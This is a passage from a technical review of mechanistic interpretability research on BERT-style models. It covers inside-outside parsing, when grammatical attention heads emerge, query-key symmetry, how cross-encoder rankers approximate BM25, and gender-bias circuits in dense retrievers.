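$$\beta(A,i,j) = \sum_{k<i} \sum_{B,C} \beta(B,k,j)\, \alpha(C,k,i-1)\, \Pr[B \to CA] + \sum_{k>j} \sum_{B,C} \beta(B,i,k)\, \alpha(C,j+1,k)\, \Pr[B \to AC]$$

The first half covers the cases where the phrase joins a neighbor on its left, and the second half covers neighbors on its right. For "fruit bat flies", the results are:

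| Phrase | Inside | Outside | Words that the outside value depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fruit" as N | 0.5 | 0.06 | "bat", "flies" |
| "bat" as N | 0.3 | 0.1 | "fruit", "flies" |
| "flies" as V | 0.4 | 0.075 | "fruit", "bat" |
| "fruit bat" as NP | 0.15 | 0.2 | "flies" |
| Whole sentence as S | 0.03 | 1 | none |

The inside value for "fruit bat" is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. The outside value for "bat" is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.1$, the product of the probabilities of the rule S → NP V, "fruit" as a noun, and "flies" as a verb. Multiplying a phrase's inside value by its outside value gives the probability of producing the sentence with that phrase in it. The product is 0.03 in every row because the sentence has only one possible structure.

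Now suppose "bat" is masked. Its outside value stays the same, because it never depended on the word in that position. The gap could also hold a verb, as in "fruit attracts flies", and the outside value for that is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. The probability of each word $w$ in the gap is then

$$p(w) = \frac{\sum_A \beta(A,i,i)\, \Pr[A \to w]}{\sum_A \beta(A,i,i)}$$

where $A$ runs over the word types, here N and V. This gives "fruit" 33 percent, "flies" 27 percent, and "bat" and "attracts" 20 percent each. If the last word were "attracts", which can only be a verb, the gap would have to hold a noun, and the probability of "attracts" there would fall from 20 percent to zero.

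Given only "fruit", a noun and a verb would be equally likely. A causal decoder can compute any phrase's inside value once it reaches the phrase's last word, but it cannot compute the outside value for position 2 while at position 2, because that value depends on position 3. It could compute the value at position 3, but that would be too late to help predict the second word.

Zhao and colleagues prove that on text from such a grammar, the inside-outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible masked-prediction loss, because it computes the exact probability of each word given all the others. Any other method that computed the same probabilities would do equally well, and the theorem does not imply that training will find the inside-outside algorithm.

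### A hand-built parser and the trained models

To show that a transformer could run the algorithm at all, Zhao and colleagues designed one by hand. Its lower layers compute inside probabilities, starting with the shortest phrases. In layer $\ell$, one head at position $i$ attends only to position $i + \ell$, and another only to position $i - \ell$, so that both ends of a phrase receive what they need to compute its probability. The upper layers compute outside probabilities, starting with the longest phrases. Backward flow is therefore part of the design, since the start of each phrase has to read from its end. (The design also replaces the usual softmax in attention with a simpler function.)

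The exact version is much larger than BERT. A grammar estimated from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-annotated structure, has about 1,600 types of phrase and word. With this grammar, the exact version needs 49 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and vectors of about 80,000 numbers for a 25-word sentence. The smaller BERT model has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers.

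Zhao and colleagues then kept only the 20 most common phrase types and 45 word types, and compressed the calculation further. This reduced the design to 15 heads and, for a 25-word sentence, vectors of 1,275 numbers. On real treebank sentences it scored 71.3 on F1, a measure of how well the phrases it finds match the annotated ones, where 100 is perfect. The exact algorithm scored 78.8, and a crude rule that always branches to the right scored below 40. The compressed design still needs 51 layers, and they did not find a way to bring that close to BERT's depth.

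"Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?" (2023) describes several RoBERTa-style models trained on 10 million sentences generated from a treebank grammar. These sentences follow the statistics of English structure but mean nothing, so the models could not use meaning as a substitute for grammar. A small neural network given the 12-layer model's vectors recovered the phrase structure of new generated sentences with an F1 of 73.7. The inside-outside algorithm scored 81.6, and the network scored under 41 when given the input embeddings instead.

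Another of their results makes that less impressive. When the small network received the input embeddings of three adjacent words instead of one, it reached 62.7 without any transformer layers. Much of the structure is therefore easy to guess from neighboring words.

They also tested whether the model's vectors encode the quantities that the algorithm computes. They trained probes to predict, for each phrase, the product of its inside and outside probabilities for the most likely phrase type, relative to the largest such product in the sentence. The probes' only inputs were the final vectors at the phrase's first and last words. As a control, they trained the same probes to predict random numbers assigned to each pair of words. The table gives the correlations on treebank text.

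| Phrase length | Linear probe | Linear, random targets | Neural probe | Neural, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 5 words | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 10 words | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

For two-word phrases, the probes clearly detected something beyond what they could have memorized. An algorithm that combines distant words would matter most for long phrases, but for ten-word phrases the linear probe did better on random numbers than on the real probabilities, and the neural probe did only slightly better on the real probabilities.

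The trained models cannot be running the hand-built design layer by layer, because they are too shallow. A three-layer model gave nearly the same F1 as the 12-layer one (72.6). Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use "some mechanism far from the Inside-Outside algorithm" whose vectors happen to contain similar information. They also did not intervene on the vectors, and the experiments on BERT's clause boundaries had already shown that a model may not use information that a probe can read. A stronger test would change a later word so that the outside probability at a mask shifts by a known amount, then patch only the direction that the probe reads and check whether the prediction shifts to match.

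### When the grammatical heads appear

By 2019, Clark and colleagues had shown that some of BERT's attention heads link words to their grammatical partners. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained the smaller BERT from scratch three times to find out when heads learn to do this and whether the model depends on it. At regular checkpoints, they picked the best head for each grammatical relation and measured how often it found the right partner.

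The heads appeared abruptly. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, the loss dropped steeply in all three runs. The score for grammatical attention shot up at the beginning of this drop and then leveled off. Shortly afterward, the models began to do well on BLiMP, a test made up of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, which for BERT means masking each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities. (Induction heads can also form suddenly.)

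The order of events suggests that the heads make the grammatical ability possible, but both could follow from something else. Comparing finished models did not help: across 25 BERTs that differed only in their random starting point and data order, the ones with more accurate grammatical heads had neither lower loss nor better BLiMP scores. So Chen and colleagues intervened in the training itself. They ran an automatic parser over the Wikipedia part of the training text, and added a term to the loss for every pair of grammatically linked words:

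$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} \left( \max_h A^h_{ij} + \max_h A^h_{ji} \right)$$

$A^h_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in head $h$, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between linked words and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs, first after 100,000 steps and then after 300,000. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks that the researchers trained each model on afterward.

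| Training | Masked loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77, 1.55 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.75 |
| Grammatical attention rewarded | 2.39, 2.17 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.74, 0.77 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02, 1.76 | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.67, 0.62 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, 1.55 | 0.74, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.76 |

Penalizing grammatical attention throughout training lowered the BLiMP score and removed the sudden improvement in grammar. This is better evidence than a map of a finished model can give, because the network could have developed a substitute during training and did not fully do so. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for complex grammar, although the penalized model's score of 0.62 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They acknowledge that the penalty may also have weakened some related structure.

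Rewarding grammatical attention made the loss much worse without clearly improving grammar. Heads that follow grammatical links seem to be useful up to a point, beyond which they crowd out something else. Under the constant penalty, the loss began to fall sharply around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. The model's attention was less concentrated on nearby words, and the model began using long stretches of context sooner. Once a model had gone through this earlier transition, lifting the penalty no longer produced the usual jump in grammatical attention. Lifting it during the transition produced the worst models. A brief penalty at the start had a small benefit at 100,000 steps that was gone by 300,000.

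None of these results separates backward from forward flow. The measure of grammatical attention counts a link if either word attends to the other, and the penalty adds the two directions together. In "the worm", it discourages "the" from attending to "worm" and "worm" from attending to "the". A causal decoder could use only the second. Penalizing only attention from earlier words to later ones would test whether the backward half of grammatical attention is necessary, or whether heads that move information forward could replace it.

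### What each training task adds to the weights

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, looked for the effect of direction in the weights themselves. The match between a query and a key depends only on the product of the two matrices that compute them:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W x_j, \qquad W = W_Q W_K^\top$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at the position that reads and $x_j$ is the vector at the position it reads from. Each row of $W$ corresponds to a feature of the reader, and each column to a feature of the source. Transposing $W$ swaps the two roles.

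Leaving out the softmax, the derivative of this score with respect to $W$ is the matrix $x_i x_j^\top$. A training step therefore changes $W$ by a sum of such matrices,

$$\Delta W \propto \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much it would help the prediction at $i$ to read more from $j$. When a model predicts both words of a pair, each from the other, the pair adds

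$$\beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top + \beta_{ji}\, x_j x_i^\top$$

The second matrix is the transpose of the first. If the two words are about equally useful for predicting each other, $\beta_{ij} \approx \beta_{ji}$ and the sum is nearly symmetric. With $x_i = (1, 0)$, $x_j = (0, 1)$ and both coefficients equal to 1, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{for two-way training,} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{for next-word training,}$$

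because in next-word training only the later position reads from the earlier one.

Real masked training fits this account less closely. BERT predicts only 15 percent of its tokens, so most pairs contain at most one predicted token and contribute at most one of the two terms. For masking rates of 15 to 30 percent, Saponati and colleagues estimate that the symmetric updates amount to about a quarter of the rest. At BERT's rate the ratio is 0.15/0.85, or about 18 percent. In most pairs where both tokens are predicted, both have been replaced by mask tokens, so at the first layer neither carries information about the identity of the word it replaced. The derivation also follows only the direct effect of what a predicted position attends to. In a deep model, visible words also attend to each other, and predicted positions pick up the results in later layers, which could make the updates more or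 less symmetric.

For next-word training, the argument concerns how often a word provides context and how often it is the target. In a six-word sentence, the first word is context for five predictions and the last for none. A word with vector $y$ that helps to predict many others adds

$$\Delta W \propto \Big( \sum_i \beta_i x_i \Big) y^\top$$

Every column of this matrix is a multiple of the same vector, and the multiplier for column $k$ is the $k$-th entry of $y$. If words that often serve as context share a few large features, the columns for those features keep growing. When a column is large, its feature in the source word strongly affects how much other words attend to that word. Random masking balances the two roles for every word, so Saponati and colleagues expect no such bias in masked training.

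This part of the theory is weaker, and the measurements support the dominant columns better than the proof does. Over a whole sentence, words serve as context and as targets equally often in next-word training too, with 15 of each in the six-word case. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that most words in the vocabulary serve as context more often than as targets. Its conclusion that columns grow more than rows overall cannot be correct, because the squared lengths of a matrix's columns always add up to the same total as those of its rows. Growth can only be more concentrated in a few columns. Under the proof's assumptions about the word vectors, however, the columns all have the same expected size, while the rows differ.

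### Measuring symmetry and dominant columns

Any square matrix $M$ is the sum of a symmetric part $M_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top)$ and an antisymmetric part $M_n = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$. Saponati and colleagues print their symmetry score as

$$s = 2\,\frac{\lVert M_s \rVert^2 - \lVert M_n \rVert^2}{\lVert M \rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert M \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For example,

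$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_s = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_n = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries add up to 18 for $M$, 16 for $M_s$ and 2 for $M_n$. The last two sums always add up to the first, and *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) also proves this for attention heads in models that process images and text. The printed formula gives a score of $2 \times 14/18 \approx 1.56$. But the appendix of the paper that prints it says that the score lies between −1 and 1, with 1 for a fully symmetric matrix, and this matrix isn't fully symmetric. The appendix derives that range from a bound that is too tight by a factor of two. Without the leading 2, the score is 0.78 and the stated range is correct. The published scores never exceed 0.77, so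 they could have come from either version of the formula. The extra factor would double every score, so it doesn't affect comparisons between models.

The directionality score compares unusually large rows with unusually large columns:

$$d = \frac{r - c}{r + c}$$

Here $r$ is the total length of the rows whose length is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average, and $c$ is the same for columns. A score of −1 means that only columns exceed this threshold. The table lists medians across layers for some of the models.

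| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Masked | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT, smaller version | Masked | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | Masked | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ALBERT, largest version | Masked | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| ModernBERT | Masked | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | Causal decoder | 0.19 | −0.51 |
| GPT-2 | Causal decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Causal decoder | 0.17 | −0.15 |
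| Mistral-7B | Causal decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Most masked models are clearly more symmetric than the decoders, but ModernBERT falls within the decoders' range. This might be partly because it encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which $W$ alone does not capture. The directionality results are less consistent. BERT-tiny, with two layers, has the most dominant columns of any model tested, and the published list contains LLaMA3-8B twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01. The score counts only the outliers, so a few rows or columns near the cutoff can change it greatly.

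Saponati and colleagues also trained the same 12-layer architecture on the same text for each task, which removes the differences in size and data that complicate the table. Symmetry grew during masked training and stayed low during next-word training, while the next-word models developed more dominant columns. The two kinds of training still differ in both attention mask and prediction task, so either could cause the symmetry.

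### Starting from a symmetric matrix

If masked training pushes $W$ towards symmetry, a model that starts out symmetric might learn faster. Saponati and colleagues tested this by starting each layer with identical query and key matrices, then letting them change during training. They measured the speed-up as the share of training that the symmetric start saved in reaching the ordinary model's final loss.

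| Layers and training text | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Speed-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, Jigsaw comments | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26 |
| 4, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73 |
| 4, Red Pajama web text | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69 |
| 12, Jigsaw comments | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0 |
| 12, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20 |
| 12, Red Pajama web text | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35 |

The symmetric start helped in five of the six cases, but less in the deeper models. Whether it helps at larger scales is not yet known. The matrices lost some of their symmetry during training but ended up more symmetric than those with an ordinary start.

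However, the gain may not come from symmetry. Identical query and key matrices also mean that a token's score with itself is never negative, and that tokens with similar vectors tend to attend to each other from the start of training. A matrix can be symmetric without having these properties, and initializing with one that lacks them would show whether the gain comes from symmetry or from an early preference for similar tokens.

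### Why symmetric weights do not mean equal flow

It would be easy to conclude from these scores that information moves equally in both directions in BERT. The score doesn't support that, partly because the matrix $W$ for a layer adds up the matrices of all its heads. Suppose one head has the next-word matrix from the two-token example and another has its transpose:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

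Without the extra factor of 2, each head scores 0 and the layer scores 1. BERT has both previous-token and next-token heads, so a layer's matrix could look symmetric even though its heads specialize in opposite directions.

Even within one head, equal scores between two tokens do not guarantee equal attention in both directions, because the softmax normalizes the weights separately for each attending token. The scores below are invented and symmetric.

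| Reader | Score with [MASK] | Score with "catch" | Score with "worms" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| "catch" | 0 | 0 | 2.08 |
| "worms" | 1.39 | 2.08 | 1.39 |

The mask and "worms" score 1.39 with each other. The mask has no other good match, so 67 percent of its attention goes to "worms". "Worms" matches "catch" better, so only 25 percent of its attention goes to the mask.

Equal attention would not mean equal information either, because $W$ does not include the value matrices. In the first layer, the mask position can receive the identity of the word "worms", while the "worms" position can receive from the mask only the information that a word is missing. Whether the prediction uses this information depends on the later layers.

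The symmetry score also cannot distinguish a head that reads backward from one that reads forward, because transposing a matrix leaves its score unchanged. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) proves a similar limit for measures of attention patterns. In its two-token example, the later token reads the earlier one in one pattern, and the earlier token reads the later one in the other. The two patterns have the same symmetric part and differ only in the sign of the antisymmetric part, so any measure that gives the same result for a matrix and its transpose cannot distinguish them.

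Conversely, a causal decoder with a symmetric $W$ would still move information only forward, because the mask blocks the other direction whatever the scores are. *Attention Geometry* (2026) makes this point and describes 12-layer decoders trained with restricted scores. One that based its scores on a kind of distance between tokens, with no freely learned directional part, was only 0.0150 bits per byte worse than an ordinary decoder. One that combined a symmetric part with a directional part was 0.0021 worse. But the average loss can hide a larger effect on particular skills. In a separate test, converting a decoder from the combined design back to ordinary attention raised its induction accuracy from 57 to 83 percent, while its loss improved only from 0.6657 to 0.6619 bits per byte.

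## 2025 to 2026: how ranking models match a document to a query

Search engines often rank results in two stages. A fast method collects candidate documents, and a slower model then scores each one against the query. The slower model is often a cross-encoder, a BERT-style network that reads the query and one document together. Its input begins with the classification token, [CLS], followed by the query, a separator, the document and a final separator. A small classifier turns the last-layer vector at [CLS] into a relevance score. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, write this step as

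$$P = \sigma\left(w_2 \cdot \tanh(W_1 x_{\text{CLS}} + b_1) + b_2\right)$$

Here $x_{\text{CLS}}$ is that vector, $\sigma$ converts a number to a probability, and the other symbols are learned weights. The formula has no other inputs, so the document can affect the score only if information moves backward to the first position, as in BERT's sentiment classifiers. Experiments are still useful for finding the route, since [CLS] could get information directly from the document or from a comparison made at other positions.

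Developers build a cross-encoder by taking a pretrained bidirectional model, removing the output stage that predicts masked words, and fine-tuning the rest on queries and documents with relevance labels. MiniLM, the cross-encoder that researchers have traced in most detail, is further removed from masked prediction because its pretraining consisted of imitating a teacher model's attention patterns. It has 12 layers and 33 million parameters.

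### BM25 in numbers

Many search engines choose their candidates with BM25, a formula that scores a document by counting the query's words in it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{\text{TF}(t)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{TF}(t) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

$\text{TF}(t)$ is the number of times the query word $t$ appears in the document. $\text{IDF}(t)$, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few documents contain. $|d|$ is the document's length, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. The setting $k_1$ controls how quickly repetition stops raising the score, and $b$ controls the penalty for long documents.

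Take the query "Wellesley college", with invented IDF values of 6 for "Wellesley" and 3 for "college", and let $k_1 = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$.

| Document | From "Wellesley" | From "college" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, each word once | 6.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Average length, "Wellesley" twice | 7.20 | 3.00 | 10.20 |
| Twice the average length, each word once | 4.62 | 2.31 | 6.92 |
| Average length, "college" ten times, no "Wellesley" | 0 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

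A second "Wellesley" adds much less to the score than the first, and ten uses of the common word cannot make up for the missing rare one. BM25 does not count related words, so "university" would add nothing.

### From the document to the score

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, asked whether MiniLM had learned something like this formula. (They are a different group from the one that developed influence patterns in 2021.) They took 10,000 web query-document pairs and altered the documents to isolate one part of BM25 at a time.

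| Part of BM25 | Change to the document |
|---|---|
| Word count | Add a query word, such as "Quebec", at the end |
| Word count, extended to meaning | Add a similar word instead, such as "Toronto" |
| Diminishing returns | Replace "It" with "Quebec" in one sentence after another |
| Length penalty | Add sentences about something else |

They then used path patching, working down from the score to the embeddings, on 2,000 pairs with an added word.

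The search found three groups of heads. In the names below, "4.9" means head 9 in layer 4, counting both from zero. The example is the query "Where is Wellesley" with the document "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts".

| Heads | Layers | Transfer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 13 matching heads, including 4.9 | 0 to 8 | "Wellesley" in the query reads "Wellesley" and, more weakly, "college" in the document |
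| 8.10 and 9.11 | 8 and 9 | "Where" and "is" read "Wellesley" in the query |
| 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10 | 10 | [CLS] reads the query words |

All three transfers run backward here. The middle one would run forward in a query that began with its rarest word.

In the matching heads, attention from query words to document words had an average correlation of 0.50 with the similarity of the words' embeddings, compared with 0.13 in other heads. The effects of patching each head correlated at 0.99 between documents with exact matches and documents with similar words, so the model relied on nearly the same heads for both, though the late heads had a larger effect on the score for exact matches.

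Lu and colleagues tested whether the model needs the matching heads by replacing the output of all 13 with its average. For documents with an added query word, the mean score before the final $\sigma$ fell from 5.1 to −4.4, which is equivalent to a drop in the probability of relevance from 99 percent to 1 percent. For documents with an added similar word, it fell from −2.0 to −4.6. Replacing 13 other heads would show how much of the drop is specific to matching. The test also doesn't isolate backward flow, because the same heads carry information from query words to matching words in the document.

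The middle and late heads attend more to rare words. In heads 8.10 and 9.11, all the query words attend mostly to one or two of the rarest, and attention correlates with IDF at 0.78 and 0.83. An earlier version of the study, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), gives separate figures for attention from [CLS] in the four late heads.

| Head | Correlation with IDF | Average IDF of the words it reads |
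|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| 10.4 | 0.78 | 2.17 |
| 10.7 | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| 10.10 | 0.21 | 1.46 |

Lu and colleagues describe head 10.10 as the head for common words. The low average supports this description, but the weak positive correlation does not. Together, the four heads seem to gather evidence about the whole query into [CLS] while treating rare and common words differently.

The evidence on repetition and length is mixed. In most matching heads, attention from the query to a repeated word rose sharply at the word's first appearance and then leveled off, much as the effect of word count does in BM25. The main text of "Pathway to Relevance: How Cross-Encoders Implement a Semantic Variant of BM25" reports that attention fell as unrelated sentences made the document longer, but its appendix reports that attention rose. The model gave the longer documents lower scores, but the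 study doesn't establish how.

### Where the model stores word rarity

BM25 looks up a word's rarity in a table. MiniLM appears to have a similar table in its embedding matrix $W_E$, which has a row for each of about 30,500 tokens. Lu and colleagues split the matrix into simpler pieces by singular value decomposition:

$$W_E = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ contains one number per token, each $v_i$ is a direction in the embedding space, and each $\sigma_i$ is the size of the piece. In the largest piece, a token's number had a correlation of −0.71 with its IDF, so rare words tend to have low values.

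A correlation does not show that the model uses these numbers, so the researchers edited them. For a query such as "computer science department number", they compared the documents "computer computer computer" and "science science science". Editing the number for "computer" to make the word seem rarer raised the first document's score more than the second's, and the opposite edit lowered it. Both effects reversed slightly at some edit strengths. The first edit also made [CLS] attend more to "computer" in head 10.1, as a BM25-like weighting would require.

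This is good evidence that the stored number affects the score. But the edit alters "computer" in both the query and the document, so it could also change how well the two match. In a separate check, the matching heads' attention had a correlation of only 0.14 with the rarity numbers, which makes this less likely.

### How well the approximation works

If MiniLM combines matches and rarity as BM25 does, a simple formula should reproduce its scores. Lu and colleagues fitted

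$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \left( a_i r_i + b_i m_i + c_i r_i m_i \right)$$

where $r_i$ is the rarity of query word $i$ according to the embeddings, and $m_i$ is the total attention it gives to the document in the 13 matching heads. The last term multiplies the two, as BM25 does. On queries of up to five tokens, the predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25 itself. That corresponds to about two-thirds of the variation in the scores, against 18 percent for BM25. The comparison favors the approximation, since its weights come from fitting the model's scores and its inputs come from the model itself.

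The match strength $m_i$ counts only attention from the query to the document, which is backward attention. The good fit therefore means the amount of backward attention helps predict the score, but a correlation alone cannot show that the score depends on it.

On 12 other collections, with new weights for each query length, the median correlation was 0.84. The approximation was less successful at ranking documents. On nDCG@10, which measures how near the top of the first ten results the relevant documents appear, the cross-encoder averaged 0.51, BM25 0.53 and the approximation 0.45. Lu and colleagues describe the approximation's score as 88 percent of the cross-encoder's effectiveness, but a version with random inputs scored 0.35, or 69 percent.

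The circuit explains well how word matches contribute to the score, but it leaves some of the score's variation unexplained. Some of that variation may come from the feed-forward layers (MLPs), which the study did not analyze, from other heads, or from interactions that a linear formula can't express.

### Which transfers the ranking depends on

Vast and colleagues checked the route with different methods, on more data, and in two larger cross-encoders, the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of MonoBERT. Eight of the ten MiniLM heads that ranked highest on their gradient-based measure of importance were among the 13 matching heads.

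They also learned a set of masks that blocked as much attention as possible without changing the predictions much. In MiniLM, the remaining connections ran between the query and the document in the early and middle layers, then mainly into the query in layers 8 and 9, and finally from the query to [CLS]. With these masks, nDCG@10 on a 2019 test set fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. This supports the idea that document information passes through the query words before reaching [CLS], which Lu and colleagues had inferred partly from attention maps. In the MonoBERT models, [CLS] also attended directly to the document.

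When Vast and colleagues blocked all attention within and between the query and the document, the models ranked at chance or below on the kind of data they had trained on. When they instead blocked [CLS] from receiving any information, the ranking performance of MiniLM and the smaller MonoBERT fell little until the block extended to the last few layers, so most of the information that [CLS] needs for ranking reaches it near the end.

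These blocks can give misleading results. Vast and colleagues let [CLS] attend only to itself in every layer, which should have cut it off entirely from the query and document, but MiniLM still kept about 80 percent of its ranking performance. This happened because they set the blocked weights to zero after normalization, as Lasri and colleagues had done in their agreement experiments, so the size of the remaining weights still depended on the hidden tokens. For example, if [CLS] gives itself a weight of 0.6 beside a relevant document and 0.3 beside an irrelevant one, that difference still distinguishes the documents after the other weights are set to zero. Blocking the scores before normalization would prevent this, but it would also increase the remaining weights.

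Other studies redesign the model to test whether a ranker could do without a given transfer. In *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders* (2023), Schlatt, Fröbe and Hagen found that query tokens do not need to attend to the document for effective ranking. The document tokens can attend to the query instead, but their evidence still has to move backward to [CLS]. *MICE* (2026) does the opposite, removing attention from the document to the query and letting the query attend to a fixed representation of the document. This makes it up to 2.5 times as efficient as a standard cross-encoder, while its rankings remain competitive. So a ranker can apparently match words in either direction, and MiniLM's reliance on query words that attend to the document is one of several solutions.

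### The same input in a causal decoder

None of these experiments gave a causal decoder the cross-encoder's input, but the result can be worked out from the decoder's attention mask. [CLS], in the first position, could attend only to itself, so its final vector and the resulting score would be the same for every query and document. The query words could not attend to the document, which comes after them. The document words could attend to the query, so matching could take place there, but the classifier would have to take its score from a later position, such as the final separator.

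Reordering the input as document, query and then scoring token would restore much of MiniLM's circuit, because its first and last steps would both run forward. Only the sharing of evidence among query words would suffer, because "Where" comes before "Wellesley" and could not attend to it. A BM25-like calculation therefore doesn't inherently require backward flow. The cross-encoder needs it because its scoring token comes first and the document comes last. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026), which ranks documents by the attention they receive in a decoder, puts the candidates before the question so that the question's tokens can attend to them.

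Researchers have started to study the internal workings of decoder rankers too. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how attention changes as a decoder learns to score relevance.

### Contextual decomposition

Path patching is slow on models like these because it needs two runs for each component it tests. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, proposed a method that needs one. It divides each vector into a part $\beta$ that comes from the component under study and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else, and carries both through the network. To study a head, the researcher assigns its average output to $\gamma$ and the difference from that average to $\beta$. An attention layer then passes on

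$$\beta_i^{\text{out}} = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \beta_j^{v}, \qquad \gamma_i^{\text{out}} = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \gamma_j^{v}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the usual attention weight and the superscript $v$ marks the two parts of the value vector. Suppose one number in a head's output is 5 and its average is 3, so $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 3. If a later head copies that number with a weight of 0.4, it passes on 0.8 from $\beta$ and 1.2 from $\gamma$. The average size of $\beta$ at the receiving components measures the head's influence on them.

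Hsu and colleagues tested this on a BERT model fine-tuned to extract a grade of prostate cancer from pathology reports. The 2,907 reports averaged 471 tokens, and the model was 85.8 percent accurate. Each level of the circuit took 1 hour 52 minutes to find, compared with 3 hours 37 minutes for path patching. The circuit had a faithfulness of 46.0 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for path patching and about 1 percent for random circuits. But it contained 30 heads, each counted at a single token position, while the path patching circuit contained 18. The extra heads could account for the small advantage in faithfulness.

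Here too, evidence about the grade has to move backward to [CLS]. Hsu and colleagues did not separate backward from forward flow, although their circuits record each head's token position.

Contextual decomposition would miss part of the mechanism in MiniLM because it treats the attention weights as fixed. Making "computer" seem rarer affects the score partly by making [CLS] attend to it more, and the method would not attribute that change to the embedding. It could still trace what the heads copy once the attention weights are set.

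### Gender signals in document rankings

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, August 2026) applied circuit methods to a bias in search. It studied five bi-encoders, all bidirectional models from the BERT family. A bi-encoder converts the query and the document into vectors separately and compares them only at the end, so no information can flow between the two inside the network.

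The test set had 118 queries for which gender should not matter, such as one about career opportunities in nursing. Each query came with one relevant and one irrelevant document, each in male, female and neutral versions. Documents with gendered words tended to score lower than neutral ones, and male versions higher than female ones.

Activation patching located the score difference at the gendered words, starting from their embeddings. Path patching then identified a few heads in the last two layers of the six-layer DistilBERT models, most importantly 5.3 and 5.11. Averaging out these heads narrowed the score differences, especially between male and female versions. It did not narrow some of the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions, where the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?" The heads evidently carry information about word matches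 as well as gender, so removing them to reduce bias could also damage the ranking.

Chen and colleagues also found that adding a male-to-female direction to the heads' outputs favored the female documents, and subtracting it favored the male ones. A similar change to the embeddings reduced the differences whichever way they applied it, possibly because it acted as noise.

Two of the DistilBERT models show how the choice of output affects backward flow. One takes its document vector from [CLS]. When the gendered words were patched in that model, the effect faded in the later layers while the effect at [CLS] grew, as expected if attention moves the information back to the first position. The other model averages the vectors at all positions, so information about a gendered word can affect the result without moving to another position. In this model, the effect stayed at the gendered word, and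 patching the attention outputs did almost nothing. The two models were also trained on different data, so the choice of output may not be the only cause.

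## Early 2026: decoders retrained to fill in masked tokens

Developers began converting trained decoders into masked diffusion models, which allowed a closer comparison than the one between BERT and GPT-2. Researchers can study the same attention head before and after it gains access to later tokens.

### How the conversion works

Developers remove the causal mask from a trained decoder and continue training it on text with hidden tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model Dream began as Qwen2.5, and DiffuLLaMA began as LLaMA-2.

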